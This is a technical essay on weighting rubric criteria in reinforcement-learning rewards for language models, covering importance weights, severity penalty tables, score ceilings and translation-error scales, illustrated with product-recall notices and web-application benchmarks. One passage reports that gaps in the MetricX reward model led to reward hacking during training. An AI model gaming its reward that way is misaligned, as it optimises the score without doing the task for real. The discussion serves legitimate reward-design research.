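Each essential weight must therefore exceed the sum of all the non-essential weights. The recall rubric doesn't meet this condition, because each essential requirement has a weight of 5 and the non-essential ones add up to 10. A notice containing only the stop-use warning and the batch numbers would score 0.50, well below A's 0.75. B and C score above A only because they miss little else.

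The fixed weights in Gunjal and colleagues' table can just as easily let less important items outweigh an Essential one. One Important item and one Optional item together weigh 1.0, the same as an Essential item. In an average medical rubric, the non-essential items add up to about 3.1. A response that meets all the Essential items and nothing else scores 0.43, about half the score of one that misses a single Essential item and meets everything else.

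Operations researchers use the same reasoning when one goal must always come before another. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) plans routes for repair crews, putting completed work ahead of travel costs. It multiplies completed work by a large number M, calculated from the worst possible increase in costs, so that no saving on travel can make up for work left undone. It also recommends using the smallest M that still enforces the priority.

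Similar restraint makes sense in a rubric, because raising the essential weights can shrink the differences in advantage between responses that meet the essential requirements. Raising both essential weights to 11 satisfies the condition, and the notices then score 0.66, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.31. A's advantage falls to −0.13, so training now suppresses it. But the gap between the advantages of B and C shrinks from 0.37 to 0.13, so the policy learns less about which of the two safe notices is better. A later experiment on clinical advice tried tripling the weights of its critical criteria. Tripling the essential weights here, from 5 to 15, shrinks the gap further, to 0.09. This shrinking doesn't occur in groups where every response meets the essential requirements, because GRPO then rescales the remaining differences.

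Even with weights of 11, the condition controls only how the notices rank. If a second copy of D replaced C, the group average would fall and A's advantage would be +0.44. Training can therefore reinforce an unsafe notice even when the weighted sum ranks it below every safe one, if the group has enough worse notices.

A special rule to enforce the priority can also backfire. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to propose scientific ideas, uses a checklist of nine items, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items it meets from the whole list. The paper describes this as a strict hierarchy that puts primary items first, but under the published formula, an idea that fails two primary items and meets everything else earns 7, while an idea that meets all nine items earns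 5.

### How much of the score survives a core failure

The dominance condition gives a yes or no answer. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, define a measure of degree called failure score retention. It is the share of the score that a response keeps if it fails one core criterion and does everything else right. Where core criteria have different weights, the measure uses the lightest one, since failing that costs least:

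Failure score retention = 1 − (lightest core weight / total weight)

Negative weights count by their absolute value. If the stop-use warning and the affected batches are the core of the recall rubric, the result is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, the same as A's score.

The team applied the measure to 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional tasks and command-line work. The average was 0.950, so a response could typically fail a core criterion and lose only 5% of the points. This is partly because the rubrics have many core criteria, which together hold 83.5% of the weight. If a rubric has n core criteria, the lightest can hold at most 1/n of the total weight, so failure score retention can't fall below 1 − 1/n. With ten core criteria, it is at least 0.90 in any weighted sum.

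Aich and colleagues also checked whether the criteria with the most weight were the most essential. For each task, GPT-5.5 invented five specialists, such as a cardiologist and a documentation auditor, and judged from each one's point of view whether each criterion was essential. The team compared the number of "essential" votes with the rubric's weights. On a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones, the average agreement was only 0.195. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. Another 12 rubrics couldn't be compared because all their criteria received the same number of votes.

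The paper calls this an expert panel, but all five members are GPT-5.5. The result shows that GPT-5.5's judgments often differ from those of the people who wrote the rubrics, but not whose are right. A second experiment gives firmer evidence of how hard bad weights are to spot. The team moved weight from core criteria to others without changing the text. Of 17 quality measures designed mainly to check the criteria themselves, 16 did not change. The other, failure score retention, rose from 0.956 to 0.996 at the highest level of damage.

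### Who sets the weights

Human experts can set the weight of each criterion individually. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote criteria with weights from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. They gave almost a third of the criteria the top weight of +3, "critically important". Rubrics average 23 criteria, so one +3 criterion carries only about 6% of the total weight. Because the scale is short and the rubrics are long, the experts cannot indicate that a single failure ruins the answer.

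A language model can do the same job more cheaply. In one version of *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o reads each question and its rubric before training and divides a total weight of 1 among the criteria. Some methods, such as *MetaRubric* (2026), then adjust the weights during training. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), the model that wrote the rubric gave each criterion an importance from 1 to 5, and the criterion's weight was its share of the total. The team then kept the criteria and verdicts the same and tried other ways of combining them. The original weights did best with one judge, and a different weighting raised accuracy by just 0.27 percentage points with another. The paper suggests that the design of the criteria matters more than how their scores are combined, though it tested evaluation, not training.

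The third option is a fixed table of weights, like the one in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed weights with weights that a model chose for each task. The experiment trained agents, which are models that use tools such as web search or file management, to complete tasks safely. Each rubric covers four dimensions: whether the agent uses safe tools, whether it gives them safe inputs, whether its final response is safe, and whether it is helpful. Programs check most of the criteria. The reward is a weighted average of the four dimension scores, each of which is the average of that dimension's criteria, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

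Loye and colleagues compared a fixed set of weights for the four dimensions with weights that a language model set for each task while writing the rubric. Across three policies, the fixed weights gave safety scores between 0.1 and 3.0 points higher. Scores for ordinary tool use differed by at most one point, in either direction. The team chose the fixed weights because they were simpler and easier to reproduce. They had tuned these weights through their own experiments but had not tuned the model's judgments, so fixed weights chosen at random might not do as well.

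Their other tests show that the choice of dimensions mattered more than the weighting method. With fixed weights, removing the dimension for safe responses lowered the safety score by 12 points. Removing the one for safe tool inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8. A weight of zero has the same effect as removing a dimension, so weights can change what a policy learns. The small difference between the two weighting methods suggests only that both produced reasonable weights. The comparison also provides little evidence about weights on individual criteria, such as the stop-use warning, because it varied only the weights of whole dimensions.

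Weighting a quality more heavily does not always produce more of it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, structured descriptions of how an organisation carries out a task. Three rewards that each emphasised a different aspect of quality all did worse than the baseline reward. The one that emphasised pragmatic quality, roughly how easy the process model is to understand, led to a pragmatic score 0.120 lower than the baseline's. The paper suggests that the weighted rewards pushed the policy towards a worse kind of solution, from which it did not recover.

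### How the judge changes a weight

The judge affects how much each weight counts, regardless of who chose it. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for responses that don't. The criterion's influence on the average reward is its weight multiplied by this gain.

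Suppose the judge recognises the stop-use warning in 95% of the notices that contain it but wrongly reports one in 35% of those that don't, perhaps because they mention safety in general terms. The gain is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, so the warning's weight of 5 has the effect of a weight of 3. Refund instructions would have the same influence as the warning if the judge never made a mistake about them. When the team used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, as the judge, the average gain for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.71, and it varied widely between criteria.

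One possible answer is to learn the weights from examples with known verdicts, as OpenAI did for its safety rules. Fan and colleagues compared equal weights, a benchmark's official importance weights and learned weights in ten combinations of judge and scoring method. They measured how often each set of weights ranked a whole group of responses correctly. The official weights did better than equal weights in four combinations, worse in four and the same in two. The learned weights did better than equal weights in nine.

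This doesn't mean importance weights are wrong. The study defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response truly meets, so by its standard notice A should come first. The learned weights corrected for an uneven judge and did not account for a warning mattering more than a greeting.

Simply increasing a weight also can't make up for a poor judge. When the team used the true verdicts to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, the share of groups ranked correctly on one dataset fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain enlarges the judge's errors along with the useful signal. If a judge often misreads the stop-use warning, giving that warning more weight also increases the effect of each misreading on the score.

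## Penalties set by importance and severity: generating web applications

Importance weights don't reflect how severe a violation is. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, a team at the Chinese technology company Ant Group based each deduction on both importance and severity. They trained a model to write small interactive web applications, such as a poker quiz, each as a single page of HTML, CSS and JavaScript. Failures in these applications clearly vary in severity. For example, a button can be missing, present but unresponsive, or working but awkward to use.

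### Four checks in a fixed order

Before training, a language model expands each request to resolve ambiguities that could lead the policy to build quite different applications. It then writes the rubric from the expanded request. The policy also receives the expanded request, so it is less likely to lose points over requirements it couldn't infer from its prompt.

Each application then faces four checks, and the first one it fails determines its reward:

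| Check | What counts as failing | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | There is no HTML page to extract | 0 |
| Source code | The code has a critical or major syntax or style error | 0 |
| Execution | A critical or major fault would stop the code from running properly | 0.1 |
| Rubric | Each violated requirement brings a deduction | Above 0.2, up to 1 |

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the last three checks in a single response. It reads the code but never runs it, so for the execution check it predicts what would happen in a browser.

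This order ranks every application that passes the first three checks above every one that fails any of them. A page that loads properly but has none of the requested features earns slightly more than 0.2, while a complete game that freezes at a key point earns 0.1. Any major error in the source code reduces the reward to zero, and the judge's instructions class a "lint" error (a questionable coding habit that an automatic checker would flag) as major even if the page still works. An application that works perfectly despite a lint error therefore scores below one that has clean syntax but effectively can't run. This looks like an unintended result of combining the judge's definitions with the formula, since the hierarchy is meant to reward working code.

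### The penalty table

The model that writes the rubric assigns each requirement one of three levels of importance. A core module is a feature or control that the application can't do without, a correct rule is a calculation or behaviour that it must get right, and a rendering effect is something it must show, such as a label or message.

The judge decides severity after reading the code. A violation is critical if the required feature is completely missing. It is major if the feature is there but works so badly that the user can't continue or can't use it. It is minor if the feature largely works but has flaws in usability or polish. Together, level and severity determine the penalty:

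| Severity of the violation | Rendering effect | Correct rule | Core module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Major | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Critical | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The penalty for a broken core module is 71% of the penalty for a missing one, but for a rendering effect the figure is only 40%, so the penalties in the table are not simply one number for importance multiplied by another for severity. The policy therefore gains relatively little from a failed attempt at the most important features.

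Each requirement can bring only one deduction, at the highest severity that applies. If a difficulty menu is both ugly and unresponsive, the application loses 0.25 for it, not 0.33. A program then adds up the penalties and truncates the total just below 1:

P = min(sum of the penalties, 1 − ε)

R = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P)

Here ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the reward above 0.2. If every application in a group passes the first three checks, the 0.2 and the 0.8 don't affect GRPO, because the advantage formula removes both. They matter only when some applications in the group score 0 or 0.1.

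The team works through an invented bug in the poker quiz, whose rubric has 17 requirements, including one to track the percentage of correct answers. The code counts a question as answered only when the player gets it right, so the display shows 100% after the first correct answer, however many mistakes the player has made. This is a major violation of a correct rule, so P is 0.12 and the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.904. The reward would have been 0.968 if the judge had rated the bug minor and 0.80 if it had rated it critical.

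### The recall notices under the penalty table

To apply the table to the recall notices, suppose that essential requirements count as core modules, important ones as correct rules and optional ones as rendering effects. The result depends on how the judge grades a missing heading, greeting or date:

| Answer | What it leaves out | Reward if all omissions are critical | Advantage | Reward if optional omissions are minor | Advantage |
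|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop-use warning | 0.72 | +0.93 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| B | Heading, greeting, date | 0.64 | +0.19 | 0.952 | +1.24 |
| C | Refund instructions, heading | 0.68 | +0.56 | 0.784 | +0.33 |
| D | Stop-use warning, affected batches | 0.44 | −1.67 | 0.44 | −1.54 |

If every omission is critical, B loses 0.15 for each of its three omissions, or 0.45 in total, while A loses 0.35 for the missing warning. A, the unsafe notice, therefore ranks first. The advantages are the same as under the importance weights in the previous section, but with A's and B's swapped.

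Grading the optional omissions as minor reduces B's total penalty to 0.06 and ranks the two safe notices highest. But the judge would have to interpret its instructions loosely to do this, because they define a critical violation as a completely missing feature, and the heading is completely missing. A judge that grades the omission as minor because headings don't matter much counts importance twice, since the table already includes it.

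Rating severity helps more when a response tries to meet the requirement. If a notice names eleven of the twelve affected batches, the judge could call the violation minor, and the reward would be 0.936. A notice that names none would get 0.72.

The definitions suit software better than safety notices, though, because a missing feature in an application is usually at least as bad as a broken one, while false information in a warning can be worse than none. A notice that lists the wrong batch numbers counts as a failed attempt at the requirement, so the violation is major and the reward is 0.80. That is more than the notice with no batch numbers gets, even though the wrong numbers could lead owners of dangerous products to believe those products are safe.

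Lower penalties for trivial faults also don't cap their total. Eighteen minor rendering faults carry a total penalty of 0.36, which is slightly more than the penalty for a missing core module and the same as the total for three major violations of correct rules.

One remedy would be a separate cap on the total deduction for optional requirements. With a cap of 0.05, and every omission still graded critical, B would score 0.96, C 0.76, A 0.72 and D 0.44. The safe notices would then rank first however the judge graded the missing headings. The cap has to be below 0.10 here, because C loses 0.25 for the refund instructions and A loses only 0.35. The Ant Group reward limits only the overall deduction.

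As with importance weights, training can still reinforce an unsafe notice if the group contains a worse response. For example, if the judge grades the optional omissions as minor and a fifth response is so garbled that it scores 0, A's advantage rises from −0.02 to +0.42.

### One missing timer, five deductions

Unlike a weighted share, the penalty formula doesn't divide by the length of the rubric. Each deduction therefore stays the same size relative to the gap between applications that pass the first three checks and those that fail one, however long the rubric is. With a longer rubric, an application can also reach the limit on P in more ways.

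In the poker quiz, four missing rules are enough to reach the penalty limit. Fourteen of the quiz's 17 requirements are correct rules, two are rendering effects and one is a core module. If an application failed all of them completely, the penalties would add up to 4.15, about four times the limit.

A single omission, such as a missing countdown timer, can do this. Five requirements concern the timer. The page must display it, it must run for 10, 5 or 3 seconds depending on the difficulty, and the player must lose the round when it runs out. The rubric lists these requirements separately because each can fail on its own, but an application with no timer fails all five. The judge is instructed to report one finding per affected requirement, so the penalties add up to 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. Truncation reduces this total to just under 1, and an otherwise flawless quiz earns just over 0.2. If the score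 were instead the weighted share of requirements met, with the critical penalties as weights, the same quiz would keep 70% of the score.

Once P reaches the limit, further violations do not change the reward. The quiz without a timer could also lose its scoring, answer feedback and chart of probabilities and still get the same reward. Two applications of very different quality would then get the same advantage. If every application in a group reached the limit, the group would provide no training signal. This is most likely early in training or on difficult requests, when the policy would benefit most from higher rewards for the failures that came closest to succeeding.

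The example also shows how much the penalties depend on the importance levels. In the quiz, only the menu for choosing a difficulty is classed as a core module. Displaying the five playing cards and letting the player choose an answer are both classed as correct rules. The penalty is therefore 0.35 for leaving out the menu and 0.25 for leaving out the cards. A language model assigned these levels, and the team deliberately left them uncorrected in the example.

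### What the training runs compared

The policy was Ling-3.0-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, of which it uses 5.1 billion for each token. The team first trained it to imitate other models' applications, then used GRPO on 3,626 requests with groups of eight. They tested several rewards from the same starting point on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive applications, and averaged each result over eight evaluation runs:

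| Training after the supervised start | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.85% |
| All-or-nothing rubric reward | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, with extra penalties for faulty code in every response | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, with token weights that depend on the advantage | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward barely raised the score, while the graded reward raised it by six points. This may be partly because the team selected requests that were still difficult for the policy and that produced applications of visibly different quality. Such requests suit a graded reward, since an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal when no application in a group is perfect.

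The graded reward introduced the penalty table, the validity checks and partial credit at once, so any of the three could be responsible for the six-point gain. The team did not train with a simple count, with importance weights alone, or with the same penalty for every severity. The experiment therefore supports graded rewards for this task, but it can't show that grading severity improved the results.

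The largest gain, 8.25 points, came from using the judge's findings to give tokens different weights in training. The judge also quotes the code behind each fault, and a program finds the matching tokens and related code elsewhere on the page. In a response with a negative advantage, quoted code gets 3 times the usual weight and related code gets 1.5 times. In a response with a positive advantage, the code linked to faults keeps its usual weight and everything else gets 1.2 times.

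The team also tried penalizing faulty code in all responses, including those with a positive advantage. This gave the 37.00% result, which is better than no token weighting but worse than the final method. They suggest that these penalties may override the group comparison when a response has faults but is still better than the others in its group.

As in *Rubrics to Tokens*, omissions are hard to locate, and they carry the largest penalties in the table. The instructions forbid the judge to attribute an omission to the place where the missing feature could have gone. When the judge finds faults but the program can't locate any of them in the code, every token gets the same weight.

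The benchmarks use their own scoring procedures instead of the training reward, so the policy's improvement was not limited to higher scores from the training judge. The full method raised the score on ArtifactsBench, a second benchmark, from 71.71 to 76.19. MiniAppBench pass rates rose at every difficulty level and in five of six subject areas, but fell from 31.58% to 24.14% in the sixth, tools.

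### Penalties that shrink as violations accumulate

With truncation, each violation deducts its full penalty until the limit is reached, and further violations deduct nothing. A smoother alternative is to shrink the penalty with each violation. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test of visual reasoning in video-generating models, scores each rubric item as 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of times the video violates it. One violation lowers the item's score from 1 to 0.5, a second to 0.33 and a third to 0.25. He, Wei and colleagues reason that once a video has broken a rule repeatedly, another violation adds little information.

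Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LabInstruct*, adapted the formula to violations of different requirements. Their benchmark has 204 tasks in which a model generates a video of a laboratory procedure from a picture of the workspace and written instructions. Each requirement has a weight of 1 if it is "Critical", 0.5 if "Standard" and 0.25 if "Supplementary". The score for one aspect of the video is

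S = 1 / (1 + V)

where V is the total weight of the requirements that the video fails. Fu and colleagues call V the accumulated severity, but "Critical" here describes the requirement, and the weights exist before anyone sees a video. The judge says only whether the video meets each requirement, or that it can't tell, which also counts as a failure. By the usual distinction, this is a measure of importance with a curve applied to it.

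If we treat the recall notice as a single aspect and class its essential requirements as Critical, important ones as Standard and optional ones as Supplementary, B and C both score 0.57, A scores 0.50 and D scores 0.33. Unlike a truncated sum, the formula never reaches a floor where further violations go unpenalized, so a notice that fails four essential requirements still scores lower than one that fails three.

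However, several trivial faults can still outweigh a serious one, because within one aspect the curve changes the gaps between scores but never their order. Five Supplementary failures give V = 1.25, which is worse than one Critical failure. The curve also makes a small fault reduce the score most in the best responses. A missing heading lowers the score by 0.20 in an otherwise perfect notice but by only 0.06 in one that already lacks the safety warning.

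*LabInstruct* scores four aspects of each video: whether objects stay consistent, whether the actions are right, whether they have the right results, and whether the physics is plausible. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. This is meant to keep a high score in one aspect from hiding a low score in another, but a video with one Critical failure and no other faults still gets 0.84. The benchmark therefore multiplies the mean by a completion factor, which is 1 if the video meets every Critical requirement, 0.5 if it fails one and 0 if it fails more. A visible break in the scene or a safety violation also makes the final score zero.

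These extra factors change the results considerably. Wan 3.0, a commercial model from Alibaba, had the highest average before they were applied, 81.0, but fell to third place with a final score of 44.4. The factors also make the score depend heavily on a few verdicts. LTX 2.3, a weaker model, had a final score of 22.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and 3.0 with human raters, who were much less willing to accept that a procedure was complete.

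Fu and colleagues also tried dividing V by the total weight of the requirements in each aspect. Scores before the extra factors were applied rose by 9.4 to 16.4 points, but the eight models kept the same ranking, and their final scores changed by only about a point. Averages over many tasks can hide changes in individual comparisons, so this is weak evidence about training, where the reward ranks a few responses to one prompt.

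### Severity weights from translation

Translation researchers were weighting errors by type and severity long before rubric rewards existed. Two European research projects developed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) between 2012 and 2018. Professional translators highlight each error and record its category and severity, rather than giving the translation an overall mark. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to the method, describes a score that multiplies the number of errors by a weight for their type and a multiplier for their severity. The default multipliers are 0, 1, 5 and 25, from neutral to severe. Every type has a default weight of 1, so errors are weighted only by severity unless someone changes the type weights.

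Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM for a large study at Google. They gave minor errors a weight of 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones. They chose 5 because it best balanced ranking translation systems stably with telling them apart, so the weight doesn't estimate how much more harm a major error does. They dropped the "critical" grade because they expected raters to disagree about where major ended and critical began. Ant Group's definition, a completely missing feature, is easier to apply, but only because it leaves out harm.

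Their scheme also limits the effect of trivial faults. Minor punctuation errors have a weight of only 0.1, so they mainly separate translations that are otherwise equal. A punctuation error that changes the meaning counts as major and gets the full 5. Raters also mark no more than five errors in each segment, usually a sentence, and choose the most severe. Five minor errors add up to 5, so minor errors alone can at most equal one major error. A rule like this would have kept the missing heading, greeting and date from lowering notice B's score more than the missing warning lowered A's.

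Other versions of MQM do divide by length. *LQM* (2026) adds up penalties of 1, 5 and 25, divides the total by the number of words and subtracts the result from 1, with a floor at zero. One critical error reduces a 25-word translation to zero but leaves a 100-word translation with 0.75, though either may mislead a reader just as badly. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations from the ancient physician Galen, rates each translation both by its score alone and under a rule that fails any translation with a critical error. The study found that average scores did not fully capture differences in reliability. The models' average quality was similar on two texts, but their results were less dependable on one of them.

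Researchers later began to train with these severity grades. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) used errors marked by human translators to fine-tune translation models directly. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning instead. A model called xCOMET marked the errors and their severity, and every word got a reward according to its grade. With this method, researchers can change the numbers attached to each severity while keeping the rest of the training the same. The web application experiment lacked that comparison.

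They tried five scales on English-to-French translation. COMET22, an automatic measure of translation quality, gave these results:

| Scale | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
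| Smoother scale | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Reversed smoother scale | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Standard MQM weights barely beat a scale that ignored severity, and neither improved on supervised training by this measure. The smoother scale gained more than a point. Ramos and colleagues conclude that large jumps between grades make learning unstable. A scale designed for comparing finished translations may therefore be a poor training reward, even if it ranks the errors correctly.

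The evidence for smoothness is less clear because the scales also differ in sign. When each word has its own reward, a scale with only positive values can favour longer translations, and one with only negative values can favour shorter ones. GRPO with one reward per response doesn't have this problem, since adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Sign can't be the whole explanation, because reversed MQM has no negative values and did worst. All five scales lowered a measure of character overlap with the reference translations by about seven points. Human raters preferred translations from word-level rewards to those from sentence-level rewards in one of two tests, but they did not compare the severity scales.

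Google's translation team nevertheless used the default MQM weights to train a released model, TranslateGemma. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes five reward models, one of which marks errors by severity and turns them into rewards for individual tokens. Professional translators used MQM to compare the largest version with the original Gemma 3 model in ten language pairs. TranslateGemma made fewer or less serious errors in seven pairs and was about equal in the two with German as the target language. It was worse from Japanese to English, with a penalty of 13.4 against 11.6, because it mistranslated more names. Supervised training and the four other reward models also contributed, so the results don't isolate the effect of the severity weights.

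Another of the five rewards came from MetricX, a model that predicts an overall score on the MQM scale without listing the errors. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects bad translations that MetricX fails to recognise and reports that such gaps lead to reward hacking during training. From the score alone, nobody can tell which error MetricX missed or how severe it rated the others.

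## A maximum score after an essential failure: documentation and patient-interview benchmarks

Importance weights and penalties both let a response recover from an essential failure by doing enough other things well. A ceiling limits how far it can recover. The judge scores the response as usual, but if the response fails an essential requirement, its reward can't exceed a fixed maximum k:

R = min(S, k) if an essential requirement fails

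R = S otherwise

S is the score before the ceiling, k, is applied. If k is zero, the ceiling becomes a gate, like the one *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses in training. The benchmarks DoGBench and PsyInterviewee set ceilings above zero, but only for evaluation. One team put ceilings in its reward for training a model to write user interfaces, then replaced them after comparing the reward with what happened when someone used the interfaces.

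### The 60-point ceiling in DoGBench

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can write user documentation for open-source software. An agent receives a copy of a project and either a code change or a report that something is missing from the documentation. In 205 of the 292 items, the agent should edit the documentation, and a rubric written for that item scores the edit, or patch. In the other 87, the agent should leave the documentation unchanged.

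The rubrics contain 3,273 criteria, about 16 per patch. A requirement always applies, and a conditional criterion applies only if the patch does something that makes it relevant. Meeting either earns one point. A guardrail forbids something, such as an invented command. Violating it costs one point, but respecting it earns nothing, so an agent can't collect points for mistakes it had no reason to make. The score is

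S = 100 × max(0, criteria met − guardrails violated) / (requirements and conditional criteria that apply)

Each criterion also has a priority from P0 to P3. A criterion is P0 if failing it is enough on its own to send the patch back for revision. Typical P0 failures are describing the product's behaviour wrongly, giving an unsafe instruction, or leaving out something readers need to complete their main task. About a quarter of the criteria are P0. If a patch fails any of them, its score can't exceed 60.

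If ten criteria apply and a patch misses only one, a P0 criterion, the ceiling lowers its score from 90 to 60. A patch that meets only five of the ten and misses a P0 criterion scores 50 with or without the ceiling. If a patch meets all ten but violates a P0 guardrail by inventing a command, the violation lowers its score to 90 and the ceiling then lowers it to 60.

The paper's examples of P0 failures all resemble the patch at 50. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, documented a new data type but failed two P0 criteria, partly because it left an outdated entry in the reference pages. It scored 44.4. The paper also lists four patches by human writers that the projects had accepted despite P0 failures. One includes instructions to store a password in one part of a system and run the software in another, which can't read the password. The four patches scored between 31.2 and 55.6, so the ceiling didn't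 change any of their scores.

Liu and colleagues introduced the ceiling so that success on many secondary criteria could not offset a critical defect. Otherwise they weight all criteria equally, because the maintainers who reviewed the rubrics disagreed about lower priorities, such as whether style mattered and whether full coverage was better than a short, simple path for the reader. A ceiling avoids most of this dispute, since people need to agree only on which failures are critical. The team set the ceiling at 60 as a policy choice and did not estimate it from the time maintainers spend on corrections or from the patches they accept.

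The paper doesn't report how often the ceiling lowered a score. P0 failures were common, and even GPT-5.6 Sol, which avoided them most often, produced a patch without one for only 32 of the 82 items in the main test that needed an edit. But the median score of the patches on these items was between 33 and 50 for each of the seven agents, so the ceiling can have lowered at most half of any agent's scores. It would matter more for a stronger agent that met nearly all the secondary criteria but still missed something critical.

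The recall notices are closer to that situation. If every requirement counts equally and the two essential ones are P0, A falls from 87.5 to 60 and D from 75 to 60, while B stays at 62.5 and C at 75. Both safe notices now rank above both unsafe ones, even though a greeting still counts as much as a warning. But B leads the unsafe notices by only 2.5 points. If it had also left out the contact number, it would have scored 50, below the two notices that never tell customers to stop using the product.

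### What a ceiling does in training

Combining a ceiling with the importance weights gives a wider margin. The table shows each notice's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets, under two ceilings and under a rule that multiplies the score by 0.4 after an essential failure.

| Answer | Weights only | Ceiling of 0.6 | Ceiling of 0.4 | Multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 (+0.19) | 0.60 (−0.61) | 0.40 (−1.00) | 0.30 (−0.82) |
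| B | 0.85 (+0.93) | 0.85 (+1.14) | 0.85 (+1.11) | 0.85 (+1.08) |
| C | 0.80 (+0.56) | 0.80 (+0.79) | 0.80 (+0.88) | 0.80 (+0.90) |
| D | 0.50 (−1.67) | 0.50 (−1.31) | 0.40 (−1.00) | 0.20 (−1.16) |

The ceiling of 0.6 lowers A's reward by 0.15 and the group average by only a quarter as much, which makes A's advantage negative. In this group, any ceiling below about 0.717 would make it negative.

The ceiling also preserves more of the difference between the two safe notices than heavier weights do, because it leaves their rewards unchanged. The gap between the advantages of B and C is 0.35 with a ceiling of 0.6, compared with 0.13 under essential weights of 11. A lower ceiling can still shrink the gap by increasing the spread of the whole group's rewards. With a ceiling of 0.4, the gap is 0.23.

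### Where to set the ceiling

A ceiling of 0.6 works for these four notices but would fail for others. A notice with only the warning and the batches scores 0.50, so A would still outrank it.

To guarantee that no essential failure outranks an acceptable response, the ceiling must lie below the worst acceptable score. If a response is acceptable whenever it meets every essential requirement, its worst possible score is the essential requirements' share of the total weight. With E for the combined essential weight and T for the total, the condition is

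k < E / T

The ceiling for the recall rubric must be below 0.50, because at exactly 0.50 A would tie with the bare notice. If a company also required refund instructions or a contact number, the worst acceptable score would be 13/20, or 0.65, and a ceiling of 0.6 would be low enough.

The right ceiling therefore depends on the rubric. For the average medical rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the ceiling would have to be below 0.43. In DoGBench, P0 criteria make up only about a quarter of the list, so a patch that passed them all and little else would score far below 60. The benchmark's ceiling prevents a patch with a critical defect from earning a high score, but that patch can still outscore one with no critical defects.

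A ceiling can also be too high. It has no effect if it is above the rubric's failure score retention, which is the highest score a response can keep after a core failure (0.75 for the recall rubric). The expert rubrics that Aich and colleagues studied had an average retention of 0.95, with 83.5% of the weight on core criteria. A rubric with those averages could use a ceiling as high as 0.83 and still rank every core failure below every response that meets the core criteria. A program could calculate both limits from each rubric's weights, so the rubrics need not share one fixed ceiling.

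They also recommend a check that needs no formula. The author scores one successful response and one that misses a major requirement, and makes sure the scores differ meaningfully. The plainest successful response that the author would still accept is the best test of a ceiling, because a polished one would leave a large gap even if the ceiling were too high.

A minimum score for acceptable responses also separates them from failing ones. *KWBench* (2026), which tests professional work, gives zero to any response that fails a mandatory requirement and at least 0.40 to every other response.

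### Cutting off or scaling down

The ceiling of 0.4 meets the condition, but it removes the difference in reward between A and D, even though D omits the batches as well as the warning. If every notice in a group fails an essential requirement and would otherwise score above the ceiling, they all receive 0.4 and the reward contributes nothing to the update. This would happen often with a policy that rarely writes an acceptable notice.

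Multiplying the score by 0.4 after an essential failure avoids the tie, leaving A at 0.30 and D at 0.20. No notice with such a failure can exceed 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, so all of them stay below the bare notice at 0.50. In a group where every notice has an essential failure, the multiplication has no effect because GRPO removes the common scale. The policy can then learn to include the batches before it learns to include the warning.

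Weights and penalties share a drawback in that both can reinforce a bad response when most of the group is worse. Suppose a group of sixteen contains one B, one A and fourteen Ds. After multiplication, the average reward is about 0.247, so A's advantage is +0.34 and training reinforces a notice without the safety warning. Under the ceiling of 0.4, A and the Ds all get the same reward and B pulls the average above it, so all fifteen unsafe notices get negative advantages. Any rule that ranks A above D can reinforce A when the group has enough Ds, while a rule that ties them can't, as long as at least one response in the group scores above the ceiling. An author therefore has to choose between rewarding progress among failures and never reinforcing a failure when the group contains a better response.

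Setting different score ceilings for different failures also preserves some of the ranking. The graders' instructions in *UniClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on real-world tasks, cap the score at 0.30 for ignoring the task's main restriction on sources, 0.55 for a result that the agent could have guessed or made up, and 0.85 for missing only minor files or logs. Individual tasks add their own ceilings, such as 0.40 for just returning the first five search hits. The benchmark uses these ceilings for evaluation, not training. For the recall notices, a ceiling of 0.45 for one essential omission and 0.35 for two would put A above D and keep both below 0.50. In the group of sixteen, though, A would again get a positive advantage.

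### PsyInterviewee: ceilings that almost never apply

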